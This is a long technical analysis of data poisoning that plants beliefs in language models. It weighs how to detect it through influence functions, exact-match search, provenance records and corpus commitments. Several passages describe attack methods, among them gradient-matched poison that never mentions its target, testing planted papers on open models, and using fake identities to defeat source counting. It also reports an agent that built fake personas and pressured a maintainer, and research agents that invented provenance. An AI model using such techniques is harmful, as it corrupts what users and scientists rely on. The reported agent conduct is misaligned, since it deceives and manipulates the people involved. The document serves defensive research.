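If the best clean rival has a prior of 0.001, a contamination of 0.001 is enough to give a planted hypothesis that fits equally well a posterior of about 50%. The other 99.9% of the clean prior is on hypotheses that the data have eliminated, so it offers no protection. The last row uses the number of formulas that Martín and colleagues searched for dark matter haloes, on the assumption (not theirs) that each gets the same prior. In a search that large, a contamination of one part in ten thousand could give the planted formula a posterior of 93%.

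*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) notes that the contaminated prior differs from the clean one by at most ε in total variation, so no event's prior probability changes by more than ε. But for a hypothesis that started at one in a million, adding 0.001 raises the log probability by 6.9 nats. Someone comparing the two priors as a whole would see almost no difference, and the conflict test would not flag the planted hypothesis, because that hypothesis predicts data that the surviving rival also predicts.

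The bound is much milder for some problems, which helps explain why comparing hypotheses is especially vulnerable. Sivaganesan considers a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test and asks whether the child's true score is above 100. He sets ε to 0.1, a hundred times larger than in the example above, but requires the contaminated prior to keep a single peak and a median of 100. The posterior probability then ranges only from 0.89 to 0.91. If q could be any distribution, the same arithmetic gives a range of about 0.82 to 0.92, which is wider but still not alarming. The contamination has a limited effect because the clean prior already gave scores near 115 a reasonable probability.

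It makes sense to require a prior over test scores to be smooth, since nobody would believe one with a spike at 113.7. Lists of equations or verbal hypotheses have no such natural smoothness. A language model's prior can make one hypothesis a hundred times as probable as another that looks similar, and a reader would have no obvious reason to find that odd.

ε is the share of the prior probability that tampering has moved elsewhere, not the poisoned share of the training corpus, and nobody has measured how the poisoned share affects ε. Planted text about car makers could make up 1% of a corpus and leave the prior over enzyme mechanisms unchanged, while a few planted papers on an obscure mechanism might change its prior a great deal. A developer could estimate the share of planted text by inspecting the corpus, but estimating ε would require the prior that the model would have had without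 that text. The bound is still useful for working out how small ε would have to be for a given conclusion to be safe.

### Deleting measurements instead

An attacker who deletes or duplicates measurements changes the log Bayes factor instead of the prior. Naveiro and colleagues consider an attacker with full knowledge of the data, the prior and the model.

Naveiro and colleagues' experiments show that deleting very little data can reverse a decision. One uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator requires a new home in Lake County to install equipment if the expected health cost of the gas exceeds the cost of the equipment, which is $2,000 in their stylised accounting. With the full data, the expected health cost is about $2,188. The attacker may delete only homes outside Lake County, which makes the tampering less obvious. Removing seven homes in five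 other counties lowered the expected health cost to $1,976 and reversed the decision, because the statistical model uses data from other counties to help estimate each one. They chose Lake County because its margin was narrow, so most counties would presumably take more deletions.

Another experiment used zinc measurements from 152 sites along the river Meuse. The clean analysis found more zinc where flooding is frequent, with an estimated effect of 0.42 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). After the attacker deleted 20 sites, the estimate fell to 0.05 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.30). The deleted sites were spread along the river and were not just the most extreme ones, so someone who saw only the remaining 132 would have had trouble spotting a pattern.

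A good fit does not protect against this either, because the remaining measurements are genuine and the model may describe them well. But comparing the altered file with the surveyors' original would reveal the missing homes, and duplicates would be visible in the altered file itself.

An analyst without the original file can still measure how exposed the conclusion is to deletions. Naveiro and colleagues note that their method can also serve as an audit, by finding the smallest set of deletions that would overturn a decision. They cite earlier work in which Tamara Broderick and colleagues examined ordinary statistical findings in the same way. The audit measures exposure in observations, just as the log posterior odds give the number of nats of prior shift that would overturn a comparison of hypotheses. In Lake County, deleting seven of 919 homes is enough to overturn the decision, which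 makes it fragile even if nobody tampered with the data.

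## Tracing a hypothesis's weight back to documents

Unlike deleted measurements, a shifted prior leaves no gap in the data, so an investigator has to look for its cause in the training corpus. Data attribution methods estimate which training documents caused a given model output. Researchers mostly apply them to answers and facts. To apply them to a prior, an investigator would treat the number that a research program puts into Bayes's rule as the output.

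### Choosing the quantity to explain

For a program that scores sentences, that number is

f = log P(text of H₁ | opening) − log P(text of H₂ | opening)

where the opening is the neutral phrase before each hypothesis. This f is the log prior odds, and a prior shift is a change in f. For a program like AutoDiscovery, f would be the log probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false", after the program's own question. A program that counts proposals has no such simple formula, because one hypothesis can appear in many wordings.

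The choice of f affects which documents rank highest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier small enough to calculate influences exactly. Measuring the raw score of an answer instead of the model's loss significantly changed the ranking of training examples. Both rankings were exact, so the difference came from the choice of quantity, not from calculation errors.

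Measuring a document's effect on f, the difference between the two hypotheses' log probabilities, helps filter out irrelevant documents. Suppose a general review of enzyme chemistry raises the log probability of both sentences by 0.04 nats, because it makes their shared vocabulary more predictable. A planted paper raises H₁ by 0.02 and lowers H₂ by 0.01. An investigator who looked only at H₁ would rank the review first, but on f the review scores 0 and the planted paper 0.03. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of contrast between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. They reason that the two differ only in the property under study.

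### The influence function

The direct way to measure a document's effect on f is to remove it, train the model again and recalculate f. Doing this for every document would take millions or billions of training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adopted in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence of document d on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

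Each factor has a plain meaning:

- L(d) is the document's loss, the negative log of its text probability. Its gradient ∇L(d) lists how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers. Training on the document moves those numbers in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over the whole corpus rises when the internal numbers move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's push in directions that the rest of the corpus holds firmly in place, and leaves it larger in directions that few other documents affect.
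- ∇f lists how the log prior odds respond to each internal number.

If H comes from the total loss over the corpus, the result is in nats. It estimates how much f would rise if the corpus contained one more copy of the document, or fall if it contained one fewer.

The idealised model that reproduces frequencies makes this concrete. Give it a single internal number, the log odds of a hypothesis against its rival, and a corpus in which b documents back the hypothesis and a back the rival. Then ∇f is 1. If p = b/(a + b) is the hypothesis's probability, one more supporting document has the gradient −(1 − p), and the curvature of the total loss is (a + b)p(1 − p). The influence is therefore

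(1 − p) / [(a + b) p (1 − p)] = 1/b

This agrees with the earlier formula for the prior shift, log(1 + m/b), when m is small compared with b.

Adding up the documents' influences understates the effect of planting when m is large. Suppose 10 genuine documents and 90 planted ones back the hypothesis. Planting the 90 moved the log odds by log 10, or 2.3 nats, but each of the 100 documents has an influence of 0.01, so the planted ones add up to only 0.9. In this model their total can never exceed 1 nat, and a heavier attack lowers the influence of each planted document. The genuine documents also get the same score as the planted ones.

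### Ranking the documents in a corpus

To rank documents, an investigator would go through four steps:

1. Fit an approximation to H, once per model. The full matrix has a row and a column for every internal number, which is far too many to store.
2. Calculate ∇f and multiply it by the approximate inverse of H.
3. Calculate the gradient of each document's loss and combine it with the result of step 2, giving one score per document.
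4. Sort the scores. The documents at the top raised H₁ the most against H₂, and those at the bottom lowered it the most.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Step 3 was the bottleneck, because calculating gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much computation as pretraining. They either searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or compressed many queries so that one pass over the documents covered them all. With the second approach they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a fraction of the corpus. If 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, were hidden among 3.2 billion, roughly the number behind the open OLMo 2 models, a random sample of 10 million documents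 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

Their results suggest that model outputs usually depend on many documents. Influences above 0.1 nats were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a document with an influence above 1 nat. But influence was uneven, since the top 1% of sequences carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence in a 22-billion-parameter model.

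Larger models drew on documents with related themes, while the smallest drew mostly on documents that shared phrases with the query. But the scores fell to nearly zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order. A search based on "the drug slows the enzyme by competing with its substrate" might therefore miss a paper that mentions the competition first and the drug later. An investigator could guard against this by searching with both orders.

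The estimates describe how a model responds to a small change near its final state, which can differ from the effect of retraining it from scratch. Grosse and colleagues also studied only pretrained models, whereas AutoDiscovery queries a tuned assistant.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to an entire corpus. It used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4, which contains 160 billion tokens of web text in 365 million passages. The paper's method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and saves it, so it needs to process the corpus only once. The saved index takes up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also reduces the weight of gradient patterns that all the queries share, such as those from the question template,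 and scales every gradient to the same length so that long, unusual passages do not dominate. Because of this scaling, the scores are not in nats, so they can be used to rank documents but not to measure the size of a prior shift.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on about 5,400 simple facts, such as the country a college is in. They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that favors passages containing the query's rarer words, and with Gecko, which compares passages by meaning. They checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

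| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state each fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

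Many of the influential passages strengthened a general expectation. For example, when the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different man, the political scientist Alemayehu Mariam. The prediction was probably based on the Ethiopian name. Other passages supplied a step in an inference, such as stating that someone was born in Amsterdam when the question was about their native language. Some were irrelevant or just repeated the answer many times.

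A planted document might similarly raise a hypothesis's prior without stating the hypothesis. A dozen sound papers on one type of enzyme inhibition could make a model likely to complete any sentence about how a drug works with the name of that type. An investigator who searched for the hypothesis's wording would miss these papers, and one who found them through TrackStar might mistake them for noise.

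Some influential documents may score low because the model has already learned the information in them. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason passages stating very common facts often did not rank at the top. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a document's contribution changes during training, so a calculation on the final model misses information in earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

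### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that uses no gradients and instead finds passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens, in 3.2 billion documents, used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. A reply of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on one machine with 64 virtual CPUs, no GPUs and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

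Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the reply. A match does show where the wording occurs, which could help when a model justifies a hypothesis in suspiciously specific language. It would help less in tracing the weight the model gives the hypothesis, because a model asked whether a hypothesis is true may reply with one word that appears in billions of documents. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to a model's moral judgements and found about 86% of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision.

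Rewording also undermines exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it trailed another method by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Searching for the original wording of planted claims would run into the same problem if a developer had rewritten them in cleaner prose before training.

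### Cheaper and better-tested methods in 2026

Much of the recent work reduces storage. *LoRIF* (2026) stores each compressed gradient as a product of smaller pieces, which takes 2.3 to 20 times less storage than an earlier method of similar quality. It works on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses in a model's safety training back to documents, builds on LoRIF and stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but attributes their behaviour to instruction-tuning data rather than the pretraining corpus.

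Accuracy has been harder to improve. One test trains many models on random subsets of the data, then checks how well the attribution scores predict which models do better on a question. *STRIDE* (2026) applied this test to pretraining, with 256 subsets and models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. Two older methods, one of which simply compares words, reached correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10 out of a possible 1, and STRIDE's own method scored higher.

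Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more targeted test on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the documents that contain it. If only the first model learned the property, they knew which documents were responsible and could check whether influence functions found them. On average the top-ranked documents were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the method and model size. A scientific hypothesis is harder to isolate than a fact about two named things, because papers can support a hypothesis without mentioning it.

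Before their image-classifier experiment, Li, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They attributed this partly to approximation errors and incomplete training. More fundamentally, they argued, a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

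### Training again without the suspect documents

Retraining is the stronger test. A developer would train one model on the full corpus and another without the suspected documents, then compare f. If the log odds fall from 2 nats to 0, the documents account for the whole preference. Removing any papers that favour H₁ would lower f, so the developer should also train a third model that leaves out an equal number of unsuspected documents on the same subject instead. Each version needs several runs because f also varies with the random choices made in training.

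Few people could afford to do this with a frontier model, but a small model trained on the same corpus might give a useful indication. Developers could also continue pretraining an existing model on two versions of a smaller collection, which is closer to the method used in the belief experiments.

Retraining a model without the documents that have the highest attribution scores for a behaviour can change that behaviour less than the scores suggest. Matlin and colleagues describe how *IF-GUIDE* (2025) traced toxic language in a model of 160 million parameters to its training documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by 10% or less. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some harmless documents had also scored highly because they contained an unusual word or similar grammar.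 Penalising particular tokens during training, instead of removing documents, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

Removing the documents that state a claim might also fail to remove the claim from the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models still recalled some facts linking two names that never appeared together in the corpus, presumably by inferring them from related facts. In other experiments, models learned a rare grammatical construction from similar ones after researchers had removed every example of it. If removing suspect papers on a hypothesis barely changes f, the cause may be reviews and textbooks that repeat the papers' conclusions.

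### Comparing models that already exist

An investigator who cannot retrain a model can compare models trained on different corpora. The simplest comparison, which could settle the bixonimania question, is between a version of a model whose training data ended before the planted papers appeared and a version whose data ended after. The investigator would measure f in both, using the same wording.

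A newer model has also been trained on everything else that appeared in the meantime, so the investigator needs to compare the change in f for the suspect pair with the changes for other pairs. Suppose f for the suspect pair rises by 2 nats between versions, and the changes for 40 other pairs of rival hypotheses in the same field have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats. A change of 2.5 standard deviations would happen by chance about once in 80 pairs. This is good evidence if the investigator suspected that pair beforehand, but someone who screened several hundred pairs would expect a few changes that large. A genuine discovery published between the two versions would produce the same pattern.

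Checkpoints from a single training run are less useful. Developers shuffle their corpora, so early and late checkpoints are both trained on a mix of old and new documents, unless the developer later continued pretraining the model on newer text. Comparing different companies' models helps only if they were not trained on the same web archive.

A developer could make a cleaner comparison by training two small models of identical design, one on the full corpus and one without documents from a particular source. This would estimate the effect of the whole source, so the developer would not need to score every document.

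### Searching for poisoned data

Several groups have used attribution to find poisoned training examples, but no published study appears to report a detection rate for planted beliefs in a pretraining corpus. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) planted backdoor examples in 1% of a classifier's training set. Its method retrieved them almost perfectly, while methods based on influence functions performed poorly. These examples were much easier to find than a planted belief would be, because they all shared a planted pattern and their share of the training data was about 6,000 times larger than the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

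*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence scores as a first filter on the fine-tuning data of models that summarise documents. It ranks the examples by the size of their influence and passes the top 20% to a closer check, which takes less than an hour for a model of 400 million parameters. The filter depends on poisoned examples having unusually large effects. In a corpus like C4, the top 20% would be 73 million passages, and might not include planted documents that each had a small effect.

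The closest case to belief poisoning is *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which fine-tuned models on data containing altered facts, such as Korea in place of Canada. The models then produced the altered version 78% to 80% of the time, and never after fine-tuning on clean data. Its method scores individual words, so an investigator could pick out one contaminated fact in a long article. The altered data were in a small fine-tuning set, where a complete search takes little compute.

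Small effects are hard to find one at a time but easier to confirm as a group. Suppose 90 planted documents each have a true influence of 0.01 nats, and the estimates carry random errors with a standard deviation of 0.005. Among C4's 365 million passages, about 8 million with no influence at all would score above 0.01 by chance, so nobody would find the planted ones by reading down the list. But if the investigator already suspects those 90, perhaps because they came from one publisher, their scores would total about 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Attribution is therefore better suited to testing suspicions than to producing them, and records of who wrote each document would be the natural source of suspicions. The total is only a rough guide to the group's effect because, as Matlin and colleagues note, the scores of separate documents do not simply add up.

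### Poison that never mentions its target

An attacker can also make the planted text share no words with the behaviour it causes. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed such a technique in *Winter Soldier* so that a dataset's owner could tell whether someone had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and response made of random tokens and computed the gradient that training on this pair would produce. They then searched for other token sequences with gradients in nearly the same direction and scattered copies of them through the training data.

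Models trained from scratch learned the secret even though it never appeared in the corpus. In one test, the poisoned sequences made up 0.003% of the tokens used to train a 360-million-parameter model. The chance that an unpoisoned model would have matched the secret responses equally well was as low as 1 in 10¹⁴. Bouaziz and colleagues found no significant performance loss on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the poisoning.

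A search for the secret's wording with OLMoTrace or BM25 would find nothing. A gradient search might do better, because the attacker chose the poison for its gradient. An investigator who suspected the behaviour could calculate its gradient and look for documents that match. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and the search may fail because the attacker matches gradients in one model and the investigator would search with another.

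The experiment also differs considerably from poisoning a scientific prior, because the secrets were random strings with no competing text and the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. The procedure as described optimizes for matching gradients, not for readable prose, so developers' quality filters for web pages might remove the poison. Producing text that both matches gradients and passes as a scientific paper should be harder.

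### Closed corpora and the question of intent

Outsiders can run hardly any of these searches on commercial models. OLMoTrace needs the full training data, and influence functions need both the data and the model's parameters, which are available for only a few open models like OLMo. With a closed model, outsiders can measure f only if the company reveals token probabilities or the program relies on the model's answers to questions. They could search Common Crawl for documents about the hypothesis, but would not know which ones the company's filters had kept.

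Open models also help attackers. Matlin and colleagues note that maps from documents to abilities, which help auditors, could guide targeted poisoning. An attacker could test drafts of a planted paper on an open model, keep the one that moves f the most, and hope the effect carries over to closed models trained on similar text.

Even a perfect attribution would identify only which documents shaped a prior, not why they were written. It might show that the ghostwritten glyphosate review raised the prior of "glyphosate is safe" by half a nat, but an honest review of the same length and wording would have had the same effect. Some of the most influential documents will usually be the best papers in the field, because a prior that reflects good evidence also comes from documents.

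## Checking where the text came from

Attribution cannot distinguish the ghostwritten glyphosate review from an honest review with the same wording, but an accurate record of who wrote each one could. Such a record is part of a text's provenance, which covers who produced the text, when and where, and how it later changed. A developer who recorded the provenance of every document could group the documents by publisher or author, then test the suspicious groups with attribution methods, which work better on groups than on single documents.

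### What a provenance record contains

A record could hold seven items, and each one can expose a different kind of tampering.

| Item | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source (the site or journal) | Many documents from one publisher, such as the Pravda network | Other sites that repeat them |
| Author | One person or company behind several papers | Invented, borrowed or hired names |
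| Date | A burst of papers on one hypothesis within a few months | Planting spread over years |
| Crawl (which archive release, and when) | Wikipedia edits timed to land just before a copy | Text that stays online |
| Hash | Any change made after someone computed the hash, such as new content on a lapsed domain | Anything planted earlier |
| Later edits | Vandalism that editors undid after the copy | False text that nobody corrected |
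| Retractions | Papers that a journal has withdrawn | Papers that repeat the withdrawn claim |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a different string, so anyone with the original hash can check a copy without trusting whoever supplied it. But a planted paper has a valid hash too, so a match doesn't show that the paper is genuine.

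Authors and dates are more useful against planted science. Every early document about bixonimania came from one team, so a list of authors would have shown that the disease had no independent support. Such a list would not have helped with the glyphosate review, because the review's author list left out Monsanto's part in the writing.

Retractions can come very late. A corpus built before November 2025 would have included the glyphosate review without a warning. A developer can check its corpus against current retraction notices before each new training run, but that doesn't fix models it has already trained.

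### Comments and anonymous posting

A provenance record describes a whole document, but a planted comment is on a page that somebody else wrote. The site, author and date in the record would be those of the innocent page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three changes that would treat visitors' text differently:

1. When a program turns a web page into plain text, it could remove the comments or put them through separate filters, for example on quality or recency.
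2. Developers could flag pages that accept posts without a login, or give them less weight in training.
3. Developers could compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier.

Graf and colleagues did not test these proposals, but the effect of the first proposal is easy to calculate because their inclusion estimate is a product of several probabilities. If a program removed 95% of comments, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would need about 3.8 million attempts instead of 190,000, well above the million or so that the researchers consider feasible.

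Removing every comment would also lose useful text. On forums and question-and-answer sites, visitors' posts are the content, and they include careful answers from mathematicians as well as spam. Separate filters look better for such sites than removing all comments.

Down-weighting would affect little of the corpus, because by their counts only about 0.8% of crawled pages both show comments and accept posts without an account. It would also be less effective. Halving a page's weight halves the effect of the planted text on it, and an attacker could make up for that by posting on twice as many pages. Comparing crawls has a different weakness, since honest readers add comments too. A new comment on one page is weak evidence of poisoning, but the same claim appearing on thousands of unrelated pages between two crawls would be hard to explain innocently.

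Website owners could also make planting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. Many pages with comments run on a few platforms, such as WordPress, so a change to one of them would reach many sites.

None of these measures would stop a planted preprint, because the planted text is the page's own content. For a prior over scientific hypotheses, this is probably the larger gap.

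### Proof of training data

Provenance records are of little use to outsiders if a company keeps its corpus secret. Hashes offer a partial way around this, because a company can commit to a corpus without publishing it:

1. Before training, the company hashes every document. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one string remains, which it publishes.
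2. Later, someone with a copy of a suspect paper asks whether it was in the corpus.
3. If it was, the company reveals the chain of hashes that connects the paper to the published string, and the questioner recomputes the chain.

For a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, the chain has 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The company can also prove that a paper was absent if it sorts the document hashes first and an auditor confirms the order. To do so, it shows the two neighbouring hashes that the paper's hash would fall between. This works only for exact copies. If a developer strips the menus from a page or rewrites it in cleaner prose, its hash changes, so the company would have to commit to the original pages as well as the processed text.

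The chain proves what was in the corpus, but the company might have trained the model on something else. To let others check this, the company could save checkpoints and the order in which the model trained on the documents. A checker would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

If the company had slipped in 250 extra documents, each in a different stretch, and the checker reran 1% of the stretches, the chance of missing all of them would be about 8%. If all 250 were in one stretch, the chance would be 99%. Reruns on different hardware also give slightly different numbers, so the checker has to tolerate small discrepancies and might miss a few extra documents as a result.

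This procedure guards against a dishonest developer. It would not expose text planted by an outsider, because an honest developer would commit to the corpus without knowing it was poisoned. It would still help an investigator. For example, the makers of the chatbots that repeated the bixonimania claims could use it to prove whether the fake preprints were in their training data.

### An audit that worked on datasets

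No published study seems to have audited a training corpus for planted claims. The nearest test is an experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues on datasets that research agents find online. In about half of the 450 runs, the agent reported the planted finding without a warning. Agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to a methodological or reporting error instead of deliberate tampering.

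The agents also invented provenance. One falsely reported that the altered dataset was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan before collecting the data. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper citing the original dataset also cited the altered one. A developer who used a language model to fill in missing provenance records would have to watch for the same kind of error.

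Gyevnár and colleagues then ran a second set of 450 runs, with 150 in each of three conditions. One used a single-sentence research request. Another added an instruction to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The last added both that instruction and a provenance audit, in which the agent had to:

- look for credible publications that use the dataset;
- check social markers such as stars, downloads and citations;
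- look for anomalies in simple statistics such as the range and the mean;
- compare the dataset with others on the same subject;
- consider whether someone had manipulated the data on purpose.

| Share of runs in which the agent… | Short request | Scientist instruction | Instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| reported planted results, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
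| flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the scientist instruction, 16.67% of runs still reported the planted finding without a warning, compared with none under the audit. Agents given only the instruction usually analysed the poisoned data but then held back from endorsing the result, while the audit stopped many agents from using the data at all.

Comparison with related datasets seems to have mattered most. In a statistical model of the audit runs, the agent's score on that check had an odds ratio of about 648 for a final verdict of high risk. Statistical anomalies came next at about 145, followed by credible publications at 33 and social markers at 30. The explicit caution about manipulation was not among the strongest predictors, though Gyevnár and colleagues suggest it may have made the agents more wary.

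The agent built its verdict from the same five scores, so these ratios show which checks influenced the verdict, not necessarily which ones caught the poison. Measuring the latter would take runs with one check removed at a time, and the study didn't include any.

The two strongest checks also suit tables of numbers better than prose. A hypothesis stated in prose has no mean or range to check. It can be compared with other papers, but papers on an open question normally disagree, whereas two datasets on the same traffic stops ought to agree, so contradicting the others does not make a paper suspicious. On an obscure question there may be no other papers to compare. Gyevnár and colleagues note that all their data were tabular, and that poisoning text corpora may be more difficult but also harder to detect.

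The other checks were tested against an attacker who did not try to defeat them. The poisoned datasets were in private repositories under pseudonyms, with no fabricated papers to support them. A more patient attacker could fabricate those papers. They could also raise the download counts, because all the platforms except GitHub include downloads made by a dataset's owner.

The audit would also be hard to scale to a whole corpus. It wrongly advised against using a genuine dataset in three runs, a false-positive rate of 2%. At that rate, an audit of the 365 million passages in C4 would flag about 7.3 million clean ones. If someone had planted 250 passages and the audit caught 77% of them, it would raise about 38,000 false alarms for each planted passage it caught. This is only a rough guide, because the 2% comes from a very different task, but auditing a whole corpus would require a far lower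 false-positive rate than auditing a few datasets.

### Storing text as claims

The measures so far use provenance to decide whether to keep a document. Bengio and colleagues would instead put the provenance into the training data, which they call contextualization. Their Scientist AI would train on only two kinds of records, factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source made a certain claim, with the venue and date. Text is treated as a communication act by default.

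Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The system would record that the company said so on a certain date, and would treat the product's safety as a separate question. It would likewise record a planted paper as "these authors claimed, in this venue, on this date, that the drug competes with the enzyme's substrate".

How far such a record should move the odds depends on how much more likely the source was to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. An honest research group with noisy experiments might report competition with probability 0.6 if the drug does compete and 0.5 if it does not, so its paper would multiply the odds by 1.2. A paid author who would write the same paper either way has a probability of 1 in both cases, so that paper leaves the odds unchanged.

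In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would come to claim this, and each further copy would make the error harder to fix. They write that a contextualized dataset "has no such issue", because each copy would only teach the system more about the people who make the claim.

That is convincing for the flat Earth, which many measurements contradict. No such measurements contradict an open hypothesis, so the outcome depends on whether the system detects that the copies share a source.

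### Fifty papers from one source

Suppose someone plants fifty papers supporting one hypothesis, and each paper alone would multiply the odds by 1.2. If the system treats all fifty as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. That is 9.1 nats, about as much as ten days of counting supplied in the detector example. If the system recognises that the papers share one source, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The table gives the cases in between, starting from even odds.

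| Sources the system counts | Odds multiplied by | Shift in nats | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 25 | 95 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 9.1 | 99.99% |

The attacker therefore gains by adding identities. Fifty papers under one name cause almost no shift, while ten papers under ten convincing names cause a shift of 1.8 nats.

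The papers' agreement could expose the attacker. Even if the drug does compete, the chance that fifty independent groups would all report it is 0.6⁵⁰, or about one in 120 billion. A single party could easily produce fifty agreeing papers. A system that initially gave the single-source explanation odds of just one in a million would end up accepting it.

An attacker could avoid this by imitating the disagreement in a real field, with thirty papers for the hypothesis and twenty against. Each opposing paper multiplies the odds by 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5), so the whole set multiplies them by only about 2.7, even if the system treats all fifty as independent.

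This protection works only if groups with opposite results also publish. Where journals rarely print negative findings, fifty papers that agree are unremarkable.

The system also has to consider whether the claims share a common source. Bengio and colleagues require their system's Explainer to propose that a recorded claim is true, but they don't require it to propose that one party arranged all the claims, so the system would weigh a common source only if the Explainer happened to suggest one. They expect the system to favor true facts because people's beliefs generally have causes in the world, and one fact can explain what many people say in many places. A hidden campaign can explain the same pattern, though, and on an obscure question there may be little other evidence to separate the two.

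### False names, trusted journals and invented measurements

Contextualization relies on the names in the record, and false names are becoming easier to create. Lu and Bengio describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent had internet access and its developer's cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, created fake online identities to make the change appear independently supported, and pressed the human maintainer to accept it. The same method would work on a system that counts sources. Gyevnár and colleagues observe that science has no equivalent of a registered investigator for AI agents, that is, no lasting, verifiable identity behind each analysis.

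A captured journal is more dangerous than an invented author, because its name is genuine. Bengio and colleagues include the source and venue in each record so that the system can give reliable sources more weight. If the system had learned to give papers in a certain journal a factor of 3, one planted paper there would move the odds as far as six ordinary ones. The glyphosate review appeared in a genuine journal, and until Monsanto's emails came out in 2017, nothing in its record would have led the system to discount it.

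Fabricated measurements could do the most harm. The system treats a communication act as a claim that may be false, but it takes a factual observation as true. If someone uploaded invented enzyme measurements and the contextualization program labeled them direct observations, the system would accept them as true. The altered datasets that misled the research agents contained invented rows of this kind. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization will sometimes make mistakes, and suggest checking data quality and expressing more uncertainty where it matters for safety.

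Nobody knows how often such mistakes would happen, because Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. A working program would have to identify the author, venue and date of billions of documents, many of them anonymous, and decide which numbers somebody really measured. It would presumably do much of this with a language model trained on the same web.

They also require that nobody has curated the observations adversarially. Planting fifty papers under fifty names would break that requirement, so their argument that the system would be accurate would not apply.
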